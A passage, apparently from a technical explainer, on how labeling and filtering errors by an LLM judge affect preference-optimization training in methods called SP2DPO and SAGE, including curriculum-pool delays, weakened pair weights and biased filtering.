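| Hard | 67% | 60% |

If the judge wrongly moves a pair from the easy pool to the hard one, the pair is delayed by about a quarter of the schedule and is 14 percentage points less likely to be used. A few hundred such errors would probably be hard to detect in the final scores, since removing the pools lowered those scores by 1.5 points at most.

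In SP2DPO, a labeling error changes how strongly a pair affects training. If the product of magnitude and confidence should be 0.8 but the judges give 0.3, β falls from 0.246 to 0.111, and the pair's initial effect is less than half what it should be. The effect scales with the size of the error, and errors in opposite directions partly offset each other across the dataset.

Filtering affects a single pair most severely, because the model never trains on a pair that the judge wrongly filters out. Scattered losses may still matter little, since Lee and colleagues' model did well with fewer than a third of the pairs. A judge that consistently removes one kind of pair is more dangerous. If it mistakes subtle errors for mislabelled solutions and the developer deletes those pairs, the remaining rejected responses will contain mostly obvious errors. In the earlier example with slips and gibberish,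 this led the model to make seven times as many slips.

The answer check therefore matters more for SAGE than the judge's labels do. Only a failed check can reverse a pair, and the later selection may then favour that pair over correctly labelled ones. The most likely cases are the five pairs with low clarity and a score of 5, so a person could check them all before training.
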